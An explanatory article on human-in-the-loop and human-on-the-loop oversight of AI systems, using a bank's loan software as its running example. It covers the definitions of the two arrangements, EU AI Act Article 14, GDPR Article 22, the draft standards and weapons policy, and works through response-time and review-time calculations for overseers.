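# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of AI systems: response times, anomaly detection and how they are verified

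## What is the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop?

Human oversight of AI means that a person, called the overseer, watches what an AI system does and steps in when it goes wrong. Banks, hospitals, armies and welfare offices use it in two main forms. With a human in the loop (HITL), the system produces no effective output until a person contributes, for example by approving it. With a human on the loop (HOTL), the system acts by default, and a person can prevent, change or override what it does.

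A bank might use an AI system to decide on personal loans. The system reads each application, estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay, and produces a result of "lend" or "refuse". In the HITL version, a loan officer must open and sign each case before the applicant hears anything. In the HOTL version, the system sends the letters itself, while the officer follows the decisions on a screen and can stop one, change it or switch the whole system off. If the officer is off sick and nobody covers for her, the HITL bank decides no loans that day, while the HOTL bank still decides all of them because its system doesn't wait for her approval.

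Scholars mostly use "human in the loop" (HITL) for people who work inside the system's operating cycle and "human on the loop" (HOTL) for supervisors who intervene only when necessary, which is how *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes the existing usage. But the terms have also had other meanings, and part of the present disagreement about which arrangement is safer comes from people using the same label for different set-ups.

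### How the terms changed meaning

The "loop" was originally an engineer's control loop, in which a machine repeatedly measures and corrects its own error. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced "human in the loop" to American naval research on missile fire control. They found the phrase in a 1958 Naval Research Laboratory report and the idea in work by Birmingham and Taylor from 1954. This research treated the person as a component of the machinery, but one that was hard to describe with equations because people change how they respond as the task changes. Birmingham and Taylor wanted the operator's job to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". They knew that people also monitored machines for safety, but they treated that as a separate job from being in the loop.

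Researchers have studied monitoring as a subject of its own. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It focused particularly on supervisory control, in which the operator directs a partly autonomous machine instead of guiding every movement by hand. It also set out a ten-level scale of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts and decides whether to inform the person.

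"Human on the loop" is the newer term. The earliest use that Anderson and Fort found dates from 2000 and concerns touch-feedback devices and involves no monitoring. By 2011 other researchers were applying the phrase to people who watch software plan drone missions. Machine-learning researchers had been using "human in the loop" since the early 1990s for people who help to train an algorithm. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, see the user of an AI agent as combining several of these roles. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions with little step-by-step direction. Its user has to prevent harm, as in aviation, and authorise consequential actions, as with weapons, and may also supply training data.

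The two terms took on roughly their present meanings in the debate over autonomous weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an in-the-loop weapon can select targets and fire only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both by itself, under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input. The report counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if its operator's supervision was too limited to matter. It quoted the robotic-warfare expert Peter W. Singer, who put the time for overriding C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, at half a second. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the Pentagon called an on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". The Pentagon's 2012 directive treated such weapons as one type of autonomous weapon.

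The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of an expert group that the Commission had set up, brought the terms into general AI policy. Its definitions, which also appear in the Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published the same day, differ from the campaigners'. HITL means human intervention in every decision cycle, which the Commission called in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". HOTL means the ability to intervene during the system's design and to monitor it in operation. The power to override a decision and the power not to use the system at all appear only under a further term, "human in command". A bank analyst who helped to design the loan model and now tracks its refusal rate would therefore count as on the loop under the Commission's definition, but not under Human Rights Watch's, if she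 could not stop a single letter.

Anderson and Fort concluded that using these terms for ethical purposes was "confusing and counterproductive" and proposed a new scale of human participation instead.

### A gate and a switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) try to improve the terms by dropping the spatial metaphor and looking at what would happen without the human.

A person is in the loop of a decision process if no run of the process can produce an effective output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if every default run, meaning one in which nobody outside the process intervenes, produces an output without them, but they can intervene to prevent, change or override that output or the process itself. Baum and Laux call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch.

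The word "effective" matters because the software in the HITL bank computes an answer long before the officer opens the case, but that answer changes nothing until she signs. Since her signature is mandatory, she is in the loop however routine signing has become.

In the HOTL bank, an officer who lets a sound decision go out makes no causal difference to it. Baum and Laux do not regard her as idle, since she would have stopped the letter if it had been wrong. When she does stop a letter, she becomes necessary for that outcome, just as an officer in the loop would be. The two arrangements differ in the letters she leaves alone, which an officer in the loop would have had to approve.

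The line between in the loop and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6 of the older automation scale, in the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". On the scale this is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux see a change of kind, from required approval to a veto window, a fixed period in which a person can stop an action before the system carries it out. If the bank made this change, the officer would see the same screen and the same cases, plus a two-hour timer. If she did nothing, the applicant would wait at level 5, but at level 6 the letter would go out with the decision unchecked.

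Real systems tend to mix the two, so the definitions have to be applied to each type of decision separately. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. Similarly, a bank might let its system grant loans under €5,000 automatically and refer larger ones to a loan officer. The officer is then neither in the loop nor on the loop for lending as a whole, because small loans go out without her and large ones wait for her decision. The definitions also cover people who oversee other people. A branch manager who can overrule the loan officer is on the loop of a process that has the officer in the loop.

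### When the person on the loop can act

Some people on the loop can stop a decision and others can only learn from it. Baum and Laux sort them by timing.

In the synchronous mode, the person can act before the decision takes effect. The classic case is someone watching a live screen, but the review doesn't have to happen in real time. If the bank holds the day's letters until six o'clock and the officer reviews them at five, her oversight is still synchronous.

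In asynchronous oversight, people review the system's decisions after it has made them. For example, a credit team might read the past week's refusals every Friday, notice that self-employed applicants are faring badly, and have the model adjusted so that the next week's applicants benefit.

In the anticipatory mode, people set the bounds in advance, as when the bank's credit committee fixes a maximum loan size and lists the data that the model may not use. Baum and Laux distinguish this from ordinary design because anticipatory control applies to one particular use of a system already in service, and people can revise it after seeing how the system behaves. A choice that nobody can revise counts as design. They think this mode may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to react to them.

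Only synchronous control can change the individual decision, but one common case doesn't fit this scheme well. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant on Monday and a reviewer reverses the refusal on Thursday, after the applicant has gone three days without the loan. The reversal comes too late to be synchronous, but Baum and Laux describe the asynchronous mode as aimed at the system's future behaviour. Perhaps the simplest reading is that the reversal is a new decision.

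### Effective and nominal oversight

A person can be in the loop or on the loop and still be ineffective. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires people to monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. They assess its effectiveness by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms".

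Effective oversight measurably lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. For the bank, this means fewer wrongful refusals and fewer ruinous loans, or less damage from them, than the same system would have caused with nobody watching. Nominal oversight, or rubber-stamping, exists in the process or the paperwork but does not change outcomes. An outsider cannot tell from signatures alone which kind a bank has, because signatures don't show what would have happened without the officer.

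Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways that oversight can be effective. The person may take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The person may spot faulty outputs and decide whether to override them. Or the person and system together may do better than either alone, which also requires the person to leave sound outputs unchanged. For example, an officer who overturns correct refusals because she likes the applicant's covering letter introduces new risk.

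The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, draws a similar line. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) contrasts involvement that improves decisions with a "symbolic gesture", and gives several reasons why human involvement becomes symbolic. The best known is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If the officer signs mainly because the computer produced the answer, the EDPS regards the decision as in effect automated and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Officers also hold back for reasons that have little to do with trust in machines. They may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right, or feel unqualified to argue with it, so a bank that wants its officers to disagree with the system has to make it safe for them to do so.

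Baum and Laux distinguish oversight relationships by how far the human's judgement depends on the system. In a complementary relationship, an officer can reach a judgement without the system, by reading the payslips and bank statements and forming a view before looking at the score. In a hybrid relationship, the judgement depends on the system's own picture of the case. An officer who has spent years with the model's risk categories may come to think in them, even when she overrules a particular result. This can happen whether the human is in the loop or on the loop, and it is a problem for oversight in both cases because a check is worth less when the checker has adopted the system's way of assessing cases.

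### Does approving every decision count as oversight?

Baum and Laux give a different answer from Spain's AI supervision agency, though both have the EU AI Act in mind. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. The Act lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so the dispute applies to the loan example.

AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency, defines HITL as human intervention in every action of the system before the action takes effect. It defines HOTL as oversight in which the system acts fully automatically and a person must be able to reverse the action later. AESIA usually recommends HITL for high-risk uses and does not particularly recommend HOTL for them, because some harms to fundamental rights are hard to undo. One of its worked examples is similar to the bank's. A system proposes how much aid a family should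 receive, and a public official reviews each proposal and sets the final amount. The guidance is not binding. AESIA accepts that volume often makes it impossible to intervene in every action, yet it recommends doing so for high-risk uses even when volume is high.

Baum and Laux hold that oversight, in the strict sense, is a form of HOTL. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the job and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene, in order to substantially reduce its risks. A human in the loop has a different role, as a necessary step in the process. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but isn't overseeing the system. They accept that one person can hold both roles, but they expect problems because that person would be checking a process she also runs.

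Some of this quarrel is about vocabulary, as the bank's options show.

| What the bank does | If nobody acts | Baum and Laux's term | AESIA's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer signs each decision | The decision waits | HITL | HITL |
| Letters go out after a two-hour veto window | The letter goes out | Synchronous HOTL | No clear place: the system acts by default, but the check comes first |
| A team reviews last week's decisions | The decisions have already taken effect | Asynchronous HOTL | HOTL |
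| A committee sets lending limits in advance | The system lends within the limits | Anticipatory HOTL | No separate term; "human in command" comes closest |

AESIA objects to HOTL because the check comes too late. This objection does not apply to a veto window, or to letters that the bank holds until evening. AESIA also does not consider clicking to approve sufficient oversight. It wants overseers to be trained, and tested with deliberate errors to see whether they are paying attention. It also wants the system to record both what it proposed and what the person finally did.

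A real difference remains, and invented numbers help show it. Suppose the bank receives 210 applications a day and one officer has seven hours to review them, or two minutes each. Suppose also that the software misreads the income of self-employed people and wrongly refuses six applicants a day.

With required approval, the officer sees all six cases before any harm occurs. If she reads them properly, she can catch every one, and AESIA's preference looks right. But she has two minutes per case, and 204 of the day's 210 results are fine. If she has become used to signing, six people are wrongly refused with her approval, and the bank's records show 210 human decisions. This is Baum and Laux's objection to routine approval, and I see no answer to it within the HITL structure.

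If the credit team reviews decisions only after the fact, the refusals go out immediately and the team finds the pattern on Friday at the earliest. That is little help to an applicant who needed a car by Wednesday to start a job. The EDPS similarly notes that when reviewers check only a sample of past decisions, the harm may already have happened and errors outside the sample may never be found. AESIA's objection applies in full to review after the fact.

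Now suppose the bank holds the letters until evening and has a separate check flag the 14 most doubtful refusals, so the officer can give each of them half an hour. In Baum and Laux's terms she is on the loop, and because nothing has taken effect yet, AESIA's worry about irreversible harm does not arise. The outcome now depends on which files the check flags. If it flags the six faulty cases, she will probably do far better than she would at two minutes a file. If it misses the income error, all six letters go out without her seeing the files, which she would at least have had in front of her if she were reviewing every case.

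The bank could also keep requiring the officer's signature and have a second person check the signed cases against an independent assessment. Baum and Laux suggest a similar arrangement for workplaces where the person in the loop is the only plausible overseer. The second person would be on the loop, and the officer would be part of what they watch.

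## What do laws and standards require, and do they set numbers?

Laws on human oversight set very few numbers. They describe what an overseer must be able to do, but hardly ever how fast they must act or how many errors they must catch. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is among the most detailed of these rules, and its only number is a requirement that two people confirm certain biometric identifications. European standards bodies are drafting a more detailed standard that includes a clause on reaction time, but it has no legal force yet.

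### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 covers high-risk uses such as loan scoring, ranking job candidates and marking exams. It requires the provider, the organisation that develops or sells the system, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The Act does not define "effectively".

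Most of the detail on the European Commission's *Article 14* page is in a list of things that overseers must be "enabled" to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider of the bank's loan software must give the loan officer the means to catch a wrongful refusal, but nothing in the list requires her to catch one.

The officer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". An anomaly is behaviour people don't expect from the system, whether or not it is an error. This duty is the easiest to turn into numbers. Suppose again that the software produces 210 results a day, six of them wrongful refusals. If the officer catches four of the six, her hit rate is 67%. If she also stops ten of the 204 sound results, her false-alarm rate is about 5%. Article 14 sets no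 minimum hit rate or maximum false-alarm rate.

Overseers must also "remain aware" of automation bias. This duty concerns awareness rather than the bias itself, so a provider could arguably meet the wording with a page in the manual. But an officer at a bank can know about automation bias and still approve whatever the system recommends. The bank could measure the bias by giving officers the same faulty files with and without the system's recommendation and counting the extra mistakes they make when they see it.

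The next duty is to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows 0.2, the officer should know whether that means a one-in-five chance of default or a place in the bottom fifth of applicants. A short test would show what percentage of such questions the officer answers correctly, though Article 14 sets no pass mark.

The overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An officer disregards a result before it takes effect, but can reverse it afterwards. The natural measure is override availability, the share of needed overrides that a person could make and that would take effect in time. Read literally, "any particular situation" would mean 100%, but the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies here too, and the article sets no deadline for an override to take effect.

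Finally, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state, in which it can be left without further harm. An engineer can time the stop, but deciding what counts as safe is harder. Stopping a lending system for a day does little damage, because applicants only have to wait. But if a bank's fraud filter stops, the bank must either let every card payment through or block them all, and someone must work out beforehand which would do less harm.

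Article 14 sets only one number, which applies to remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database). The deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a gate, and it is the only case in which Article 14 itself requires a human in the loop.

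How much the second person adds depends on whether the two reviewers work "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always goes along with it, the rate stays at one in ten, though the log still shows two names. The Act's explanatory recitals allow one of the two to be the person operating the system. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is large because police and border forces are among the most likely users of such systems.

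Article 14 is addressed to providers, but deployers have duties elsewhere in the Act. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a summary by VDE, the German electrical engineering association, lists them. The bank must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the provider's instructions, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. Response time, which runs from the first detectable sign of a problem until the overseer's action takes effect, depends on both the provider and the bank. A provider can build a stop function that works within two seconds, but an officer whom the bank assigns to watch forty screens may need an hour to notice a problem.

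### When the duties start to apply

Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment nicknamed the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

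The rules are more lenient for older systems. If a private bank puts its loan model into service before 2 December 2027, the duties apply to that model only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Without such a change, the bank could run it indefinitely without meeting Article 14. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

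The amendment also moved machinery into the group of products that the EU regulates mainly through sector rules, which already included cars and aircraft. Those rules are supposed to include equivalents of the Act's requirements eventually, but for now machinery law governs an industrial robot's stop button.

Lawmakers cited late standards as one reason for the delay. Under the Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, but only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. The JRC, the Commission's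 research centre, had reported soon after the Act's adoption that the committees often struggled to agree on what new standards should cover.

### The draft European standard

The planned standard for Article 14 is EN 18229-3, drafted as prEN 18229-3. In February 2026, VDE still expected one document to cover human oversight, logging and transparency, and AESIA's guidance refers to that combined draft. Oversight now has its own part, while CEN's *prEN 18229-1* covers logging. The German standards body DIN published the oversight draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

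DIN sells the draft of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from €105.20, and only the contents list is free. The clause titles show which subjects the draft covers, but not what it requires or whether any clause contains a figure.

Several clause titles go beyond the wording of Article 14. In the part on risk management, a clause called "Reaction timeframe" comes straight after one on identifying risk scenarios. This order suggests that the provider is meant to work out a time for each scenario, based on how long a fault takes to do harm, rather than look one up. Other clauses deal with cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, with "Overload and conflict", and with reviewing who has been assigned as overseer. Article 14 mentions none of these problems, although giving an overseer too many alerts is a common cause of oversight failure.

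The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. All three resemble HOTL arrangements, and retrospective review matches what Baum and Laux call asynchronous oversight. The draft has no named category for required approval of every output, which AESIA usually recommends for high-risk uses. The closest provision is a clause for biometric systems on the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which would make the software enforce the two-person rule. Another biometric clause covers the independence of the reviewers, on which the value of a second check depends.

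The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing clause would go beyond Article 14, which requires only awareness. But the two clauses have little room for a detailed method, because both begin on page 21, as does the next topic. The clause on reaction time shares page 14 with the start of two other clauses, whereas the biometric rules run over three pages. Clauses this short are more likely to require providers to set a reaction time and run a test than to specify the time or the test.

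The draft's scope also makes a single reaction time for everybody unlikely. *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI, describes the draft as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and "not specific to any particular sector". The standard therefore has to suit uses as different as exam marking and water supply.

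### International guidance on control

ISO and IEC are jointly preparing a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 42105. The draft went to a twelve-week ballot on 24 November 2025, according to the project record (ISO/IEC, 2025). Its title includes the phrase "guidance for human oversight", so it would recommend practices rather than require them. It is not one of the standards that CEN and CENELEC are preparing for the AI Act, so following it would not by itself give a provider the presumption of conformity.

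ISO/IEC 42105 extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. An AI system is controllable if a person or another outside agent can intervene in its functioning. TS 8200 divides controllability into parts that engineers can examine separately. The outside agent must be able to observe the system's state and change it. Control must then pass from the system to the person, which has a cost, and the system must handle uncertainty during the handover. The specification also covers ways to verify and validate these parts.

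Handing control from an AI system to a person takes time, although Article 14's stop button suggests an instant. If the bank's officer takes over a stopped lending system at noon, she first has to find out which letters have gone out, which are in the queue and which applicants have half a decision. Until she knows, nobody is really in control of lending. A provider could time that interval to put a number on handover, and design the system to shorten it.

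### Rules that ask whether a human took part

The loan bank already has to follow another rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Where the bank relies on contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

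A bank could try to get around the word "solely" by hiring someone just to click. EU data protection authorities ruled this out in their guidelines, under which an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The guidelines require someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The quoted passage appears in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), where the Dutch data protection authority sought views on what real involvement looks like.

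In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused an applicant a loan, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Having a human at the bank therefore doesn't necessarily exempt the agency from Article 22.

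The Court set no numerical threshold for "draws strongly", and a simple agreement rate would be a poor basis for one. A bank may follow 97% of scores because its officers sign without reading, or because the score is good and careful officers seldom find fault with it.

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns the individual decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can control the system, so the bank could have a problem under one and not the other. Suppose it sends its letters automatically after a two-hour veto window. With a trained officer, a good screen and a working stop button, that could satisfy Article 14. But any refusal that nobody opened was still a solely automated decision, so the bank would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. If an officer instead reads every file properly and decides for herself, Article 22 would probably not apply to her decisions. But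 the system might well fail Article 14 if she has no means of noticing that the model has started to misread self-employed incomes consistently.

The GDPR sets one relevant time limit. When someone exercises their rights, including the right to human intervention, the organisation must report what it has done within one month, though it can extend this by two months in complex cases. This is a deadline for handling the request, and it starts after the decision has affected the person.

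British law has its own version of these rules, under which a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says employers using recruitment software must give every candidate meaningful human involvement, "not just those who score highly". It also rejects the argument that designing and configuring the scoring model counts as involvement. The European Commission's 2019 definition of human-on-the-loop oversight included intervening in a system's design, so an employer could meet that definition and still, in the ICO's view, be making solely automated decisions.

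In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not make human involvement in automated decisions meaningful. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains that the committee wants reviewers informed and independent enough to form their own view. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds a condition from engineering, that the reviewer must have permission and practical power to act "within the time available". This comes close to making response time part of the legal test, but neither Crick nor the committee, in its conclusion on the human in the loop, gives a figure.

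These are proposals. Ministers were due to reply to the committee by 14 November, but no reply had appeared by 1 December, when campaigners and experts complained in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) notes that British regulators currently have no power to test AI systems before release or to block those they consider too risky.

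### Weapons

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, sets no numbers either, even though a late override can kill people. The January 2023 version requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

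The directive ties oversight to time more closely than Article 14 does. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. The directive also defines a class of operator-supervised weapons, whose attacks a person can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This means response time has to be shorter than the time available, which runs from the first detectable sign of a problem until the harm can no longer be prevented. An engineer can test a particular weapon against that condition once somebody has decided what damage is unacceptable.

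Critics of the policy want a firmer principle. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law-journal article by an American military officer, argues for "meaningful human control" of the department's AI. No one could test compliance with that principle either without a figure for each weapon.

### Why the law leaves the figures out

The best argument for leaving numbers out of the AI Act is that it covers such different systems that any figure loose enough for all of them would be too loose for most. The Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". An officer who corrects a wrongful loan refusal within two hours has probably done well, because the harm happens over days, but two hours could be too late for a system controlling the pressure in a gas network. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human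 Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that the work of oversight varies too. Someone supervising an autonomous vehicle has to stay alert for long periods, while someone checking hiring or credit decisions may need training in ethical reasoning.

Numbers do appear in rules that cover a single activity, such as those for automated driving, which set limits in seconds. The AI Act mostly leaves cars, among other products, to sector law. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the UK committee would put broad principles in the statute and the detail in codes of practice, because ministers can update codes faster than Parliament can change an Act.

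Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves the detail to a standard. Because the standard is for every sector, it will probably leave the reaction time to the provider, who can leave part of the job to the deployer. A bank's compliance department may therefore end up choosing the figure that decides whether the bank has complied.

Langer and colleagues object that without concrete, testable standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". They worry most about audits that accept explanations after the fact, because a company can nearly always present what it did as the best possible option. The loan bank could defend two minutes a file, or even ten seconds, as proportionate to the small sums involved. Vague standards can also hurt careful firms. A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so a small company without a compliance department may give up on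 a system because it doesn't know whether its arrangement is lawful.

The objection is right about much of Article 14, but it applies to some duties more than others. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but has no comparable way to check whether an officer "remains aware" of automation bias, so almost any training course will satisfy that duty. A fixed number wouldn't necessarily help either. If the law required two minutes per file, an officer could open the file, wait two minutes and sign without reading it.

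A more promising course is to make providers state their own figures, as the Act already does for other things. Article 15 requires them to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test the system against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. Neither article mentions a hit rate or response time for the overseer, but the Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 9, 14 and 15, and could ask for such figures in them.

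The provider of the loan software might then have to declare that trained officers, reviewing 14 flagged files a day, caught five out of six seeded errors within the two-hour veto window. Seeded errors are known errors placed among the cases to test whether the overseer notices them. An auditor could repeat the test at the bank. A provider would be tempted to seed easy-to-spot errors, but it would have to describe its test in writing, so the bank and the regulator could compare the seeded errors with those the software actually makes.

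## How fast must a person respond?

An overseer is fast enough if their action takes effect before the harm becomes unavoidable. The target response time therefore depends on the harm, not on how fast the person can react, and a provider has to work it out separately for each kind of fault. If a bank holds its refusal letters until six o'clock, the loan officer has until six to intervene. A car driving itself towards a closed motorway lane may give its driver fifteen seconds. The "Reaction timeframe" clause in DIN's draft standard probably calls for this kind of calculation. Automated driving is a useful example because its rules contain actual numbers.

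### Adding up the seconds

Response time begins at the first detectable sign of trouble, such as when a car's cameras can no longer detect the lane markings on a motorway while the driver is watching a film. A lot then has to happen before the driver touches a control.

| Stage | In the car | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The software registers that the markings have gone | A fault that the software can't detect, so that a person has to |
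| Being alerted | A tone sounds and a message appears | A silent message on a screen the driver isn't watching |
| Turning attention | The driver looks up from the film | A phone or a laptop in her hands |
| Diagnosing | She works out what is wrong | Not knowing what the car was doing beforehand |
| Deciding | She chooses to steer, brake or both | Several plausible options |
| Acting | She takes the wheel | A reclined seat |
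| Taking effect | The car slows or changes course | A heavy vehicle or a wet road |

A "reaction time" often covers only the time between the alert and the first movement of the driver's hands or feet. If the software takes two seconds to detect missing road markings and the car takes another second to slow down, the driver has three fewer seconds to respond. A person who watches several systems may also have to deal with other alerts first.

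If T is the total time for all the stages and A is the time available, T has to be at most A in nearly every case. A designer might require P(T ≤ A) ≥ 0.99, meaning that at least 99% of responses take effect in time, and set a higher probability where failing to respond in time could kill someone. Designers can't check this requirement with an average because response times are skewed. Nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, but a few people take very long.

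An invented case shows how much the slow responses matter. Suppose response times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for lopsided data in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The median is 3 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5. To find a percentile, multiply the median by e raised to the power of 0.5 times the matching point on the bell curve:

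- 95th percentile: 3 × e^(0.5 × 1.645) = 6.8 seconds
- 99th percentile: 3 × e^(0.5 × 2.326) = 9.6 seconds

About 0.8% of responses come too late with an allowance of 10 seconds, and about 15% with an allowance of 5 seconds. The mean of this distribution is only 3.4 seconds, so a designer who looked only at the mean might underestimate how many responses a 5-second allowance would miss.

The share of late responses depends on the spread of response times as well as the median. If the standard deviation of the logarithm were 0.8 instead of 0.5, with the same median of 3 seconds, 6.6% of responses would miss the 10-second allowance, about eight times as many. A louder alarm that wakes the sleepiest drivers may therefore prevent more late responses than a better screen that saves every driver a quarter of a second.

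Fixed delays in the machine also increase late responses more than their length suggests. Suppose the 3-second median covers only the driver, and the car itself takes 2.5 seconds to detect the problem and slow down. The driver then has 7.5 seconds left, and the share of late responses rises from 0.8% to 3.3%.

It is safer to time the whole sequence on the same people than to time each stage separately and add up the results. Adding the medians usually gives a total that is too short, and adding the 95th percentiles gives one that is too long if the stages vary independently, because few people are unusually slow at every stage on the same occasion. The stages may not be independent, though, since a tired driver may well be slow at all of them.

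### A maximum for HOTL, a minimum for HITL

A person on the loop needs a maximum response time because the system continues unless they intervene. For example, if an officer is too slow to stop a wrongful refusal, the refusal letter goes out.

In the HITL bank, no decision goes out until the officer signs it, so a slow officer delays a decision but doesn't let it through unchecked. The danger is that she signs too quickly. If she approves a file four seconds after opening it, she can't have read three months of bank statements, and her signature adds nothing to the software's answer. HITL oversight therefore needs a minimum review time.

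The bank could derive the minimum in much the same way as the maximum, but from the fast end of the distribution. It would time officers who read files properly and catch the seeded errors. If their median review time was two minutes and the standard deviation of the logarithm was 0.4, the 1st percentile would be 120 × e^(−0.4 × 2.326), or 47 seconds, and 99% of proper reviews would take longer. The bank could send any faster approval to a colleague for a second look.

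A minimum review time makes most sense for approvals that agree with the system. An officer may need only five seconds to see that a payslip is missing and send the file back, and making her wait longer would gain nothing. Case-handling software can usually log the seconds spent on each decision, but a minimum time only identifies decisions that were rushed.

HITL also needs a maximum response time when waiting is harmful. If an AI system reads brain scans for strokes and a doctor must confirm each finding before treatment starts, a careful confirmation two hours later comes too late to help the patient. The hospital has to set both a minimum and a maximum, and if the shortest proper review takes longer than the patient can wait, required approval is the wrong arrangement.

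### When nobody answers

Some approval requests will go unanswered because the loan officer is ill, in a meeting or behind with her work. The bank can then hold the file, pass it to someone else, refuse the loan or approve it. This choice can change whether the bank has human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop oversight.

Suppose the software approves every file still waiting at midnight. The officer is then no longer in the loop under Baum and Laux's definitions, because the process can produce an effective decision without her. She is on the loop, with a veto window that closes at midnight, even if the bank's paperwork calls her role something else.

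This is easy to miss because on a quiet day the officer still signs everything. Suppose that on a busy day 210 applications arrive and she decides 150. The other 60, or 29%, time out and go through without a human decision. These probably aren't a random sample, because people tend to clear the simple files first and leave the doubtful ones for later. The files that time out may therefore be the ones that most needed a person.

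Automatic refusal also removes the officer from the loop, even though it seems more cautious, because a refusal is a decision too. Whether it is the safer default depends on the case. Blocking an unusual payment overnight usually does the customer little harm, but refusing a loan because the officer was ill wrongs the applicant.

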